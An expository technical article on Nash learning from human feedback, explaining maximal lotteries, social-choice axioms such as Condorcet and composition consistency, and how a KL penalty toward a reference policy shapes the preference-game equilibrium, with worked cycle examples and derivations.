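# Social-choice axioms under KL-regularized Nash preference learning

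## Preference games, maximal lotteries and the axioms at issue

Nash learning from human feedback trains language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Developers use it in the last stage of training to adjust a model that already writes fluent text toward answers that people like better. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. They often disagree, so the method has to turn conflicting judgments into one way of answering. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has dealt with the same task since the eighteenth century, with voters in place of raters and candidates in place of answers. Social choice theorists compare voting rules by axioms, which are exact statements of how a reasonable rule behaves.

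Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method, fits a reward model that gives each answer a single score, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual fitting procedure, given unlimited data and a free choice of scores, ranks answers by the average rate at which each beats a randomly drawn competitor. This is the Borda rule, which can fail to choose an answer that a majority prefers to every other. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed dropping the score and training the model as a player in a game defined directly by the comparisons. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the solution of this game is given by maximal lotteries,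 a voting rule with unusually strong axiomatic guarantees. Practical algorithms add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which changes the solution, so the guarantees do not carry over automatically.

### Pairwise judgments and majority cycles

The setting is a single prompt with a finite list of candidate answers, called responses. For responses a and b, P(a,b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, with an indifferent rater counting half for each side. Then P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1, and P(a,a) = 1/2. These shares make up the preference matrix P. The margin M(a,b) = P(a,b) − 1/2 is positive when a majority prefers a, and M(b,a) = −M(a,b). Many papers instead use P(a,b) − P(b,a), which is twice this margin. The factor of two makes no difference to the game without KL regularization.

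Majorities can go round in a circle even when every rater is perfectly consistent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three raters and three colours:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | green | blue |
| Second | blue | red | green |
| Third | green | blue | red |

Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each colour loses one contest by two votes to one, so none is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other response.

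It is not settled how common preference cycles are for language models. They seem to be rare in elections. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that cycles can happen but are probably not widespread. They also cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with fifty. A language model can write far more than fifty responses to a prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that under a common model of random rankings, the chance of a Condorcet winner goes to zero as the number of responses n grows. Up to logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n with three raters and faster with more. But in the simplest case of their model, every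 ranking is equally likely, so the population is tied on every pair and the cycles come from sampling a few raters. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect cycles in small panels with many responses, but weaker evidence about the preferences of a large population of raters.

### The preference game

Two players each choose a distribution over the responses. Each draws one response from its own distribution, and a player's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers its draw to the other player's. If the first player uses p and the second uses q, the first player's payoff is

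Σ p(a) q(b) P(a,b) = 1/2 + Σ p(a) q(b) M(a,b),

where both sums run over all pairs of responses. Write M(p,q) for the last sum. Since the 1/2 is constant, the players are really contesting M(p,q), and what one gains the other loses.

A maximal lottery is a distribution p with M(p,q) ≥ 0 for every q, which means that no opponent has a better than even chance against it. ("Lottery" is the voting theorists' word for a distribution over alternatives.) Checking opponents that always play a single response is enough, because M(p,q) is an average over such opponents. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) arrived at the same idea from machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* and called it the von Neumann winner.

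A maximal lottery always exists, and the argument is short. John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

max over p of min over q of M(p,q) = min over q of max over p of M(p,q).

A player who copies the opponent's distribution gets M(p,p) = 0, since every margin cancels against its opposite. The second player can copy the first, so the left side is at most 0, and the first can copy the second, so the right side is at least 0. The two sides are equal, so both are 0, and any p that attains the maximum on the left is a maximal lottery. When both players play maximal lotteries, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

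Now take a cycle with unequal majorities. Suppose a beats b by 65 to 35, b beats c by 60 to 40, and c beats a by 55 to 45. The margins, for the row response against the column response, are:

| M | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| b | −0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |
| c | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |

A maximal lottery must do no worse than break even against each response:

- against a: 0.05 p(c) − 0.15 p(b) ≥ 0, so p(c) ≥ 3 p(b)
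- against b: 0.15 p(a) − 0.10 p(c) ≥ 0, so p(a) ≥ (2/3) p(c)
- against c: 0.10 p(b) − 0.05 p(a) ≥ 0, so p(b) ≥ (1/2) p(a)

Together, these give p(c) ≥ 3 p(b) ≥ (3/2) p(a) ≥ p(c). All three inequalities must therefore be equalities, and the only solution is p(a) = 1/3, p(b) = 1/6 and p(c) = 1/2. By the same algebra, each response's probability in any three-way cycle is proportional to the margin between the other two.

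These probabilities have little to do with first choices. The margins above could come from 100 raters, of whom 25 rank the responses a, b, c; 35 rank them b, c, a; 20 rank them c, a, b; and 20 rank them a, c, b. Only 20 raters put c first, yet c gets half the probability. Only b beats c, and b has a low probability because a beats it so heavily. If a's lead over b grew to 70–30, c would rise to 4/7 and a would fall to 2/7.

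Munos and colleagues used a similar cycle to compare their method with RLHF. Their population has three equally common types of rater, each with one strong preference, and the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3. If one type's share falls by a small amount ε, the equilibrium moves smoothly to 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε. The rule for three-way cycles gives the same probabilities. A policy optimized against a reward model would put all its probability on one response, and would switch to another when ε changed sign.

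Maximal lotteries are usually unique, but when two responses tie exactly, every mixture of them is maximal. Brandl and colleagues note that an odd number of raters with strict rankings guarantees a single maximal lottery.

### Four axioms

A probabilistic voting rule takes the raters' rankings of a list of responses and returns a lottery, or a set of lotteries when there are ties. The definitions below follow Brandl and colleagues and the restatement in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026).

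A rule is **Condorcet consistent** if it gives probability 1 to the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. For example, suppose two of five raters rank red over green over blue, and the other three rank blue over red over green. Blue beats both other colours by three to two, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must return blue. The Borda rule is not Condorcet consistent, because it returns red, which scores 7 points to blue's 6.

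Maximal lotteries satisfy this axiom. If w is a Condorcet winner and p puts any weight on other responses, then M(p,w) = −Σ p(b) M(w,b), which is negative, so p is not maximal. Liu and colleagues proved that when there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, the equilibrium always mixes at least three responses. Brandl and Brandt also define a weak version of the axiom, which requires the rule to include among its permitted outcomes any response that wins or ties every contest.

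**Cloning consistency.** A component is a set of responses such that no rater ranks an outsider (a response not in the set) between two of its members. A rule is cloning-consistent if removing all but one member of a component leaves each outsider's probability unchanged. In the 65/60/55 cycle, replacing c with two rewordings of c must leave a at 1/3 and b at 1/6, whichever rewording the raters prefer.

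The five raters above show how the Borda rule can fail. All five rank green directly below red, so red and green form a component. When the only options are red and blue, the Borda rule picks blue by three votes to two, but adding green makes red win. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons for each case. When green was added, the version trained with RLHF switched from blue to red, while the version trained by self-play, which aims at the maximal lottery, stayed with blue.

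**Composition consistency.** This stronger axiom also governs how probability is split inside the component. A rule must first find the component's total probability by treating it as one response, then divide that total as it would if the component's members were the only responses. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the first rewording of c to the second. On that pair alone, the maximal lottery picks the first rewording with certainty, so in the full cycle the first rewording must get the whole 1/2. Three rewordings in a cycle with equal margins would each get 1/6.

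Random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and returns that rater's favourite, meets one of the two demands but not the other. Suppose three of six raters rank a over b over b′, one ranks b over b′ over a, and two rank b′ over b over a. The responses b and b′ form a component, and a keeps its probability of 1/2 however many versions of b there are. Four of the six raters prefer b to b′, so the rule applied to that pair alone would favour b by two to one. Applied to all three responses, however, it gives b 1/6 and b′ 1/3, favouring b′ by two to one.

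**Population consistency** requires that if two separate groups of raters, such as two recruitment batches, each yield the same lottery, the pooled group yields it too. Suppose a second group, equal in size to the first, has majorities of 62–38, 58–42 and 54–46 around the same cycle. Its margins are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, in the same proportions as the first group's, so its maximal lottery is also 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The pooled margins are 0.135, 0.09 and 0.045, which give the same lottery again. If a rule returns a set of lotteries, any lottery in both groups' sets must also be in the pooled group's set.

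### Components and identical copies

The word "clone" has several meanings, and the results on penalized games depend on which one is used. One is a component, a set of alternatives defined by individual rankings. Its members fare identically against every alternative outside the set, but raters may have strong preferences among them.

Two responses are identical copies if, in the matrix, they tie with each other and have the same margin against every other response. An exact duplicate of a response is both a copy and a component. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) defines exact clones more loosely, as alternatives that perform identically against all opponents outside the group, with no restriction on contests inside it.

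Brandl and Brandt point out that alternatives can form a component without being copies, and vice versa. The two rewordings of c with a 70–30 preference between them are a component but not copies. An example of the converse has ten raters. Four prefer both b and b′ to a, two prefer a to both, two rank b over a over b′, and two rank b′ over a over b. The first six split evenly between b and b′. Then b and b′ each beat a by six to four and tie with one another, so they are copies in the matrix. But they do not form a component, because four raters place a between them.

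The preference game depends only on the matrix, so it treats copies alike regardless of the underlying rankings. Moving probability from one copy to the other changes no payoff, so every split between them is maximal.

### The uniqueness theorem

These axioms conflict for deterministic voting rules. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no such rule satisfies both Condorcet consistency and population consistency. Brandl and Brandt show that population consistency also rules out cloning consistency, under the mild conditions listed below. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compared nine voting rules on Condorcet, cloning and population consistency, and only maximal lotteries satisfied all three. The Borda rule satisfied only population consistency. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method, two rules for resolving cycles, satisfied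 Condorcet and cloning consistency but not population consistency.

Brandl and colleagues proved something stronger. Maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule with both population consistency and composition consistency. Condorcet consistency then comes free. The theorem holds among rules that meet certain standing conditions:

- **Fractions only.** The outcome depends on the share of raters with each ranking, so neither the raters' names nor the size of the group matters.
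- **Convexity.** If the rule permits two lotteries, it permits every mixture of them.
- **Continuity.** If a sequence of populations approaches a limit, and permitted lotteries for them approach a limit too, the rule permits the limiting lottery for the limiting population.
- **Unanimity.** With two responses and every rater preferring the same one, that response gets probability 1.
- **Decisiveness.** Arbitrarily close to any population there is another for which the rule returns a single lottery.
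- **An unlimited supply of responses.** The rule must give an answer for every finite list drawn from an infinite stock.

Neutrality, the requirement that relabelling the responses merely relabels the outcome, is not on the list because it follows from composition consistency.

Some of these conditions are stronger than necessary. Brandl and Brandt proved a version of the theorem for the ordinary setting with a finite number of voters, using weaker forms of continuity and unanimity. Instead of unanimity, they require only that, with one voter and two alternatives, the rule does not select only the alternative the voter likes less. Even this weak condition is needed, because the rule that reverses every ranking and then takes the maximal lottery satisfies all the others. They give similar counterexamples for dropping convexity, continuity or decisiveness. Their counterpart of decisiveness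 is that adding one suitable voter breaks any tie. It is still open whether the theorem needs the outcome to stay the same when the whole electorate is replicated.

The theorem also depends on the infinite stock. In their setting, other rules satisfy both axioms when the stock is finite, although such rules can return only approximately maximal lotteries. A language model has enough possible responses to make an infinite stock a fair idealization, but the theorem does not apply to a method defined only for one fixed list of responses. Brandl and Brandt also give a version that replaces composition consistency with cloning consistency and adds weak Condorcet consistency and a technical condition that the rule's probabilities be rational.

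The two axioms in the main theorem are independent. Random dictatorship satisfies population consistency but not composition consistency. Cubing each margin in the preference game gives a rule that satisfies composition consistency but not population consistency.

Developers have practical reasons to aim at something other than the maximal lottery. Munos and colleagues penalized each player for departing from the starting model and obtained a game with exactly one equilibrium. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to choose among AI agents and adds a more general penalty, which also keeps small errors in the matrix from moving the equilibrium far. By the uniqueness theorem, any method that aims at a different lottery must break population consistency, composition consistency or one of the standing conditions.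 The theorem leaves open which of these a particular penalty breaks, and by how much, including the penalty for departing from the starting model.

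## The equilibrium with a KL penalty

Developers usually measure departure from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The starting model's distribution over responses is the reference policy, written μ. The divergence of another policy π from it is

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

where the sum runs over the responses y and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π ever gives a response that μ never gives. A policy that always gives one response y has divergence log(1/μ(y)), which is 0.69 if the reference gives y half the time, 2.3 if one time in ten, and 13.8 if one time in a million. When the response is a text, the log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one by one. A developer can therefore estimate the divergence from the texts the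 model writes during training.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing divergence from the reference policy. The preference matrix normally comes from a model fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and this model may be most accurate for responses like those of the reference policy. For very different responses, it can predict wins that real raters would not give. Developers may also need the policy to stay close to a model they know is safe. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes the weight on the penalty as reflecting trust in the preference judgments. In practice, developers mostly choose the weight by trying several values.

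### The regularized game

In the game of Munos and colleagues, a player who uses π against an opponent's π′ receives

P(π, π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

Here P(π, π′) is the player's win rate, as in the plain game, and τ > 0 is the regularization strength. Each player's payoff falls with its own departure from the reference and rises with the opponent's, so the two payoffs still add up to 1. Since a player cannot change the opponent's term, it only has to weigh its win rate against its own penalty. At τ = 0.1, always giving a response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference incurs a penalty of 1.38, which is more than the maximum win rate of 1.

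To find the equilibrium, first fix the opponent's policy q and look for the best reply. Write (Mq)(y) for the average margin of response y over a draw from q. Leaving out terms that the player cannot change, the payoff is

Σ π(y) [(Mq)(y) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))].

Now define a policy B by B(y) = μ(y) exp((Mq)(y)/τ)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, this says that (Mq)(y) = τ log(B(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting it into the payoff gives

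τ log Z − τ KL(π, B).

The first term does not depend on π and the second is largest when π = B, so B is the only best reply to q. If both players use the same policy in equilibrium, that policy is the best reply to itself:

π(y) = μ(y) exp((Mπ)(y)/τ)/Z.

In this fixed-point equation, the equilibrium policy is the reference policy with the probability of each response raised or lowered according to how well that response does against the equilibrium policy itself. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the same condition in terms of log-probabilities and note that Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, and several later algorithms are all designed to satisfy it.

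The constant Z has a simple value. Taking logarithms in the fixed-point equation and averaging over π gives KL(π, μ) = M(π,π)/τ − log Z. Since M(π,π) = 0, log Z = −KL(π, μ), and so

π(y) = μ(y) exp((Mπ)(y)/τ + KL(π, μ)).

A response that loses every comparison has the lowest possible margin, −1/2, and the divergence is never negative, so π(y) is at least μ(y) e^(−1/(2τ)). Every response that the reference can give therefore keeps some probability, however badly it loses. At τ = 0.1, it keeps at least 0.67% of its reference probability. Responses that the reference never gives have probability zero in equilibrium, since the penalty for them is infinite. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, proved a looser floor, μ(y) e^(−1/τ), which holds from the first round of training onward in a more general setting where several agents train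 against one another's policies.

### Existence and uniqueness

The best reply changes continuously with the opponent's policy, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some policy is its own best reply. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses this argument to prove that an equilibrium exists, even when some preferences are unanimous, so that some entries of P are 0 or 1. Munos and colleagues use a minimax theorem instead.

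For uniqueness, suppose that π and ρ both satisfy the fixed-point equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting one equation from the other gives

τ log(π(y)/ρ(y)) = (Mπ)(y) − (Mρ)(y) + a constant.

We multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and sum over all responses. The constant drops out because π and ρ both sum to 1. The right side becomes M(π − ρ, π − ρ), which is zero because each margin cancels against its opposite. The left side is τ [KL(π, ρ) + KL(ρ, π)]. Neither divergence can be negative, so both are zero and π = ρ.

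Munos and colleagues apply this argument to both players' policies at once, which also rules out equilibria where the players use different policies. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) uses the same cancellation to compare the equilibrium of the true game with that of a game estimated from data.

The plain game can have several equilibria when responses tie, but the game with a KL penalty has only one. For example, if only two responses are available and they tie, the margins in the fixed-point equation are all zero, and the only equilibrium is the reference policy.

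### Two responses

Suppose there are two responses, a and b, and a majority prefers a by the margin m = M(a,b). Against the equilibrium, a has average margin π(b)m and b has average margin −π(a)m. The difference between them is m(π(a) + π(b)) = m, whatever the equilibrium is. Dividing the fixed-point equation for a by the one for b therefore gives a closed form:

π(a)/π(b) = (μ(a)/μ(b)) × exp(m/τ).

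With two responses, the equilibrium odds on the preferred response *a* are its reference odds times e^(m/τ), where m is the preference for *a* minus one half and τ is the penalty. With a 60–40 preference and τ = 0.1, m/τ is 1 and the factor is e, about 2.72. If the reference policy chooses each response half the time, the equilibrium policy chooses *a* 73% of the time. If the reference policy chooses *a* only 10% of the time, the odds on *a* rise from 1/9 to 0.30, and its equilibrium probability is 23%. The maximal lottery would choose *a* 100% of the time in both cases.

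At this strength, a response with 60% support needs a reference probability of at least 1/(1 + e), about 27%, to reach one half. Stronger agreement among the raters lowers this threshold, but only so far, because m cannot exceed 1/2. Unanimous support multiplies the odds by e⁵, about 148, which raises a response's probability from 10% to 94%.

### How well a rival can do

When both players use the equilibrium policy π, each receives 1/2. If the opponent switches to some other policy q, the first player's payoff cannot fall below 1/2, because otherwise the opponent would gain by switching. Written out, this says

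P(π, q) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(q, μ) ≥ 1/2,

and moving the penalties to the other side gives the basic inequality:

P(π, q) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π, μ) − τ KL(q, μ).

It holds for every rival q. Munos and colleagues use it in proving that their algorithm converges. The formula for the best reply also shows how much room the inequality leaves. A rival q playing against π receives τ log Z − τ KL(q, π), leaving out the same terms as before, and log Z is −KL(π, μ). It follows that

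P(π, q) = 1/2 + τ KL(π, μ) − τ KL(q, μ) + τ KL(q, π).

The gap is therefore exactly τ KL(q, π). In the 60–40 example with an even reference, the equilibrium gives the preferred response 73% of the time and wins 47.3% of comparisons against a rival that always gives that response. The basic inequality guarantees 44.2%, and τ KL(q, π) accounts for the remaining 3.1 points.

A rival can thus beat the equilibrium only by going further from the reference, and its advantage is at most τ times the additional divergence. The largest possible divergence is log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the reference probability of the least likely response. So against every rival,

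P(π, q) ≥ 1/2 − τ log(1/μ_min).

Vojnović states this bound and calls such a policy an approximate maximal lottery, since an exact one wins at least half the time. With ten equally likely responses and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium wins at least 27% of comparisons against any rival.

The bound can easily become vacuous for whole texts. If the reference gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, then log(1/μ) for that answer is about 69, and the bound rules nothing out unless τ is below about 0.007. The basic inequality is more useful here because it still limits how often rivals fairly close to the reference can beat the equilibrium. The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so the equilibrium beats it at least half the time. With the 10% reference above, the equilibrium beats it 51.3% of the time.

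### A budget in place of a penalty

A developer can also limit the divergence instead of penalizing it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a game in which both players must choose policies whose divergence from the reference is within a given limit. They use this form to compare training methods with the best policy within the same limit.

The basic inequality implies that the regularized equilibrium π satisfies P(π, q) ≥ 1/2 for every policy q that diverges from μ no more than π does. No policy within the budget KL(π, μ) beats π, so π is a solution of the game with that budget. Gölz and colleagues prove this and the converse, that any solution under a budget is a regularized equilibrium for some penalty, possibly zero. Their payoff is the win rate minus the loss rate, which is twice the margin used here, so their penalty of 0.2 corresponds to τ = 0.1.

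The budget that matches a given penalty depends on the reference and the raters. In the 60–40 example, τ = 0.1 corresponds to a budget of 0.111 when the reference is even and 0.073 when it gives the preferred response 10%. If a developer fixes the budget, the effective penalty therefore varies between prompts and between groups of raters, which matters when groups are pooled.

### Reward maximization

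RLHF uses the same penalty but has no opponent. It chooses the policy with the highest average reward minus τ KL(π, μ), and the algebra of the best reply gives

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ),

where r(y) is the reward of response y and ∝ means "proportional to". The rewards are fixed before this step, whereas in the game the score (Mπ)(y) depends on the policy that it helps to determine.

The scores also have different scales. The usual Bradley–Terry reward model sets the difference between two rewards equal to the log-odds that raters prefer one response to the other. For a 60–40 preference, the difference is log 1.5, or 0.41. At τ = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, RLHF gives the preferred response a probability of 98%, compared with 73% in the preference game. In close contests the log-odds are about four times the margin over 50%, so RLHF needs a penalty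 about four times as strong to produce the same policy.

No such conversion works when raters nearly agree, because log-odds have no upper limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if every recorded comparison of a pair goes the same way, the fitted reward gap is infinite and the losing response gets probability zero, however large τ is. This can happen by chance. If 80% of raters prefer one response, three independent comparisons will all favour it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, because in ordinary RLHF the reward model tends to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite. In the preference game the margin cannot exceed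 1/2, so even when every comparison goes the same way, the losing response keeps a probability of 0.7% with an even reference and τ = 0.1.

Reward and win rate can also rank policies differently even when a single score for each response exactly predicts raters' preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. A policy that mixes the first two in the ratio 2 to 1 has an average reward of 0.73. The third response has a reward of 0.69, yet raters prefer it to a response drawn from the mixture 50 times out of 99. If these are the only two policies allowed, reward maximization selects the mixture and the preference game selects the third response. Without any restriction, both methods would select the second response, which has the highest reward. The example is relevant because a strong KL penalty can confine training to a similarly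 narrow set of policies.

### A fixed opponent

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which avoids the infinite rewards by using win rates directly. It maximizes P(π, ν) − τ KL(π, μ), where ν is a fixed opponent, namely the policy that generated the responses for the raters to compare. If that policy is the reference, the solution is

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((Mμ)(y)/τ).

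IPO thus finds the best reply to the reference μ, while the regularized equilibrium is the best reply to itself. Up to a constant, (Mμ)(y) is the average rate at which y beats a draw from μ, which is the Borda score of y against the reference. With two responses, the difference in scores is m against any opponent, so IPO and the game give the same policy.

They differ once there are three responses. In the earlier 65/60/55 cycle, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The table shows the probabilities of a, b and c in percent for this cycle when the reference gives each response a probability of one third.

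| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 45.2, 27.4, 27.4 | 98.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Regularized equilibrium | 42.2, 25.1, 32.7 | 37.0, 15.9, 47.2 | 33.3, 16.7, 50 |

IPO gives b and c equal probability because they do equally well against a uniform draw. As the penalty weakens, IPO concentrates on a, which has the highest average win rate. In the game, a policy that concentrated on a would lose to c, so c's probability rises instead. RLHF behaves like IPO on this cycle. With comparisons spread evenly over the pairs and a penalty four times as strong, RLHF's probabilities match IPO's to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

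### Quantal response equilibrium

The fixed-point equation also resembles one from economics. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium as a model of players who make mistakes. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) describes it as the equilibrium that results when random noise with a Gumbel distribution perturbs the payoffs. Each player picks the option that looks best after the noise, so better options are more likely but not certain. In the standard "logit" version, the probabilities satisfy

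π(y) ∝ exp((Mπ)(y)/τ),

where τ now measures the size of the noise. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the same condition for the unique solution of a zero-sum game in which each player receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability.

When the reference is uniform, μ(y) is the same for every response and cancels from the fixed-point equation, leaving exactly this condition. The penalties are also equivalent. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) notes that the divergence from a uniform policy is a constant minus the entropy, so penalizing the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy.

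Horwitz and colleagues call the equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium for any reference policy. With an uneven reference, however, it is the logit equilibrium of a modified preference game, in which a player also receives τ log μ(y) for giving response y, and it generally differs from the logit equilibrium of the original game. At τ = 0.1, this added term is 0.23 lower for a response that the reference gives 1% of the time than for one that it gives 10% of the time. If those were the only two responses, the raters would have to prefer the rarer one by 73 to 27 to make up the difference.

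## How the equilibrium moves as the penalty weakens

The margins and the penalty enter the fixed-point equation only through the ratio M/τ. Halving every margin therefore has the same effect on the equilibrium as doubling τ, and a penalty is strong or weak only relative to the size of the raters' majorities. If the raters and the reference policy stay fixed while τ falls from a very large value towards zero, the equilibrium moves from the reference policy to a maximal lottery, but individual probabilities can rise and then fall.

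### Strong penalties and the Borda score

When τ is large, the exponent in the fixed-point equation is small and π is close to μ. To a first approximation, Mμ can then replace Mπ, and 1 + x can replace exp(x). The divergence KL(π, μ) is of order 1/τ², so it drops out at this level of accuracy, leaving

π(y) = μ(y) [1 + (Mμ)(y)/τ + terms of order 1/τ²].

The probabilities still add up to 1 because the average of (Mμ)(y) over the reference is M(μ,μ) = 0. Up to a constant, (Mμ)(y) is the Borda score against the reference, so a strongly regularized Nash method promotes the responses that most often beat the starting model's own.

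In the 65/60/55 cycle with an even reference, the scores (Mμ)(y) are 0.033 for a and −0.017 for both b and c. At τ = 1, the formula gives a, b and c probabilities of 34.4%, 32.8% and 32.8%, close to the exact equilibrium of 34.5%, 32.7% and 32.8%. At τ = 0.1, the formula gives 44.4%, 27.8% and 27.8%, while the exact values are 42.2%, 25.1% and 32.7%, so it misses the 7.6-point gap between b and c.

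Vojnović bounded the error for τ above 1/2 by comparing the equilibrium with the best reply to the reference, which has the same first-order term. The absolute differences in probability between the two policies add up to at most 1/(2τ(2τ − 1)). This bound covers every preference matrix, so it is loose in most cases. At τ = 1 it allows a total difference of 0.5, but the actual total in the cycle is about 0.001.

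Reward-based training leads to the same scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the compared pairs are drawn evenly from a finite list, the learned rewards rank the responses by Borda count, even when raters differ in ways the reward model cannot observe, such as their income or goals. Halpern and colleagues have a version that covers any distribution of comparisons, and they trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's work on rating players.

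The reason is short. Suppose the compared responses come from the reference. At the best fit, the reward model predicts each response's average win rate correctly, a fact that Munos and colleagues also prove:

Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = 1/2 + (Mμ)(y).

The sum runs over the responses z, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry formula for turning a reward gap into a win rate. The left side increases with r(y), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. When contests are close, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4, so r(y) ≈ 4(Mμ)(y) plus a constant, and the fourfold conversion between the two methods' penalties applies here too. When contests are lopsided, the two methods still promote the same responses most, but by different amounts.

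A strongly regularized Nash method therefore behaves much like the method it was meant to replace and has the faults of the Borda rule.

The agreement depends on which pairs the raters compare. If the reference gives a and b 20% each and c 60%, the Borda scores against it are 0 for a, 0.03 for b and −0.01 for c. With a strong penalty, the preference game raises b's probability most, but a reward model trained on comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs would still favour a. Munos and colleagues argue for preference models partly because, unlike reward models, they do not depend on how the compared responses were sampled. The matrix P has this property, but the regularized equilibrium still depends on the reference, because the penalty keeps the policy close to it and, when the penalty is strong, the reference is also the main opponent.

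The game and the best reply to the reference first come apart in the terms of order 1/τ². Apart from a constant, the only one that the best reply lacks is

(1/τ²) Σ μ(z) (Mμ)(z) M(y,z),

again inside the square brackets. It rewards a response for beating the responses that the first-order term promoted. In the cycle, the first-order term promotes a. Since c beats a and b loses to it, c moves ahead of b even though their Borda scores are equal.

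Halpern and colleagues show that under RLHF the ratios π(y)/μ(y) are ordered by Borda score at every penalty strength, whereas in the preference game they are ordered by win rate against π itself. Weakening the penalty therefore makes RLHF favor higher-ranked responses more strongly without changing the ranking, but it can change the ranking in the preference game.

### Distance from the reference

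Let π be the equilibrium at penalty τ, and let ρ be the equilibrium at a smaller penalty σ. The basic inequality applies to each of them, with the other as the rival:

P(π, ρ) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π, μ) − τ KL(ρ, μ)

P(ρ, π) ≥ 1/2 + σ KL(ρ, μ) − σ KL(π, μ).

The left sides add up to 1. Adding the inequalities and cancelling gives

0 ≥ (τ − σ) [KL(π, μ) − KL(ρ, μ)].

Since τ is larger than σ, KL(π, μ) cannot exceed KL(ρ, μ). The divergence from the reference therefore never falls as the penalty weakens.

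The divergence from the reference rises strictly as the penalty weakens, unless the equilibrium does not move. Keeping the exact gaps in the two inequalities, τ KL(ρ, π) and σ KL(π, ρ), shows that the divergences can be equal only if π = ρ. A policy can satisfy the fixed-point equation at two different penalties only if it is the reference, which happens when all responses have the same Borda score against the reference. One example is a three-response cycle with equal majorities and a uniform reference.

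There is also a ceiling. Let p be any maximal lottery. No policy beats p more than half the time, so P(π, p) ≤ 1/2. The basic inequality with p as the rival gives

1/2 ≥ P(π, p) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π, μ) − τ KL(p, μ),

and hence KL(π, μ) ≤ KL(p, μ). This holds for every maximal lottery, including the one nearest to the reference. However weak the penalty, the equilibrium never goes further from the starting model than it would have to go to reach a maximal lottery.

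The exact form of the inequality gives a stronger result:

KL(p, π) ≤ KL(p, μ) − KL(π, μ).

If p gives every response some probability, every response exactly ties with p, and this inequality becomes an equality. The maximal lottery's divergence from the equilibrium is then its divergence from the reference minus the equilibrium's divergence from the reference. In the 65/60/55 cycle with an even reference, the maximal lottery's divergence from the reference is 0.087. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium's is 0.022, about a quarter as large.

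### The limit at zero penalty

Assume that the reference gives every response some probability. (If it does not, the same argument applies to the game played with only the responses that it can give.) Dropping a term that is never negative from the basic inequality leaves

P(π, q) ≥ 1/2 − τ KL(q, μ)

for every rival q. Now take a sequence of penalties that shrinks to zero. The policies form a closed and bounded set, so the equilibria along some part of the sequence converge to a policy π₀. The term τ KL(q, μ) goes to zero, so P(π₀, q) ≥ 1/2 for every q, which makes π₀ a maximal lottery.

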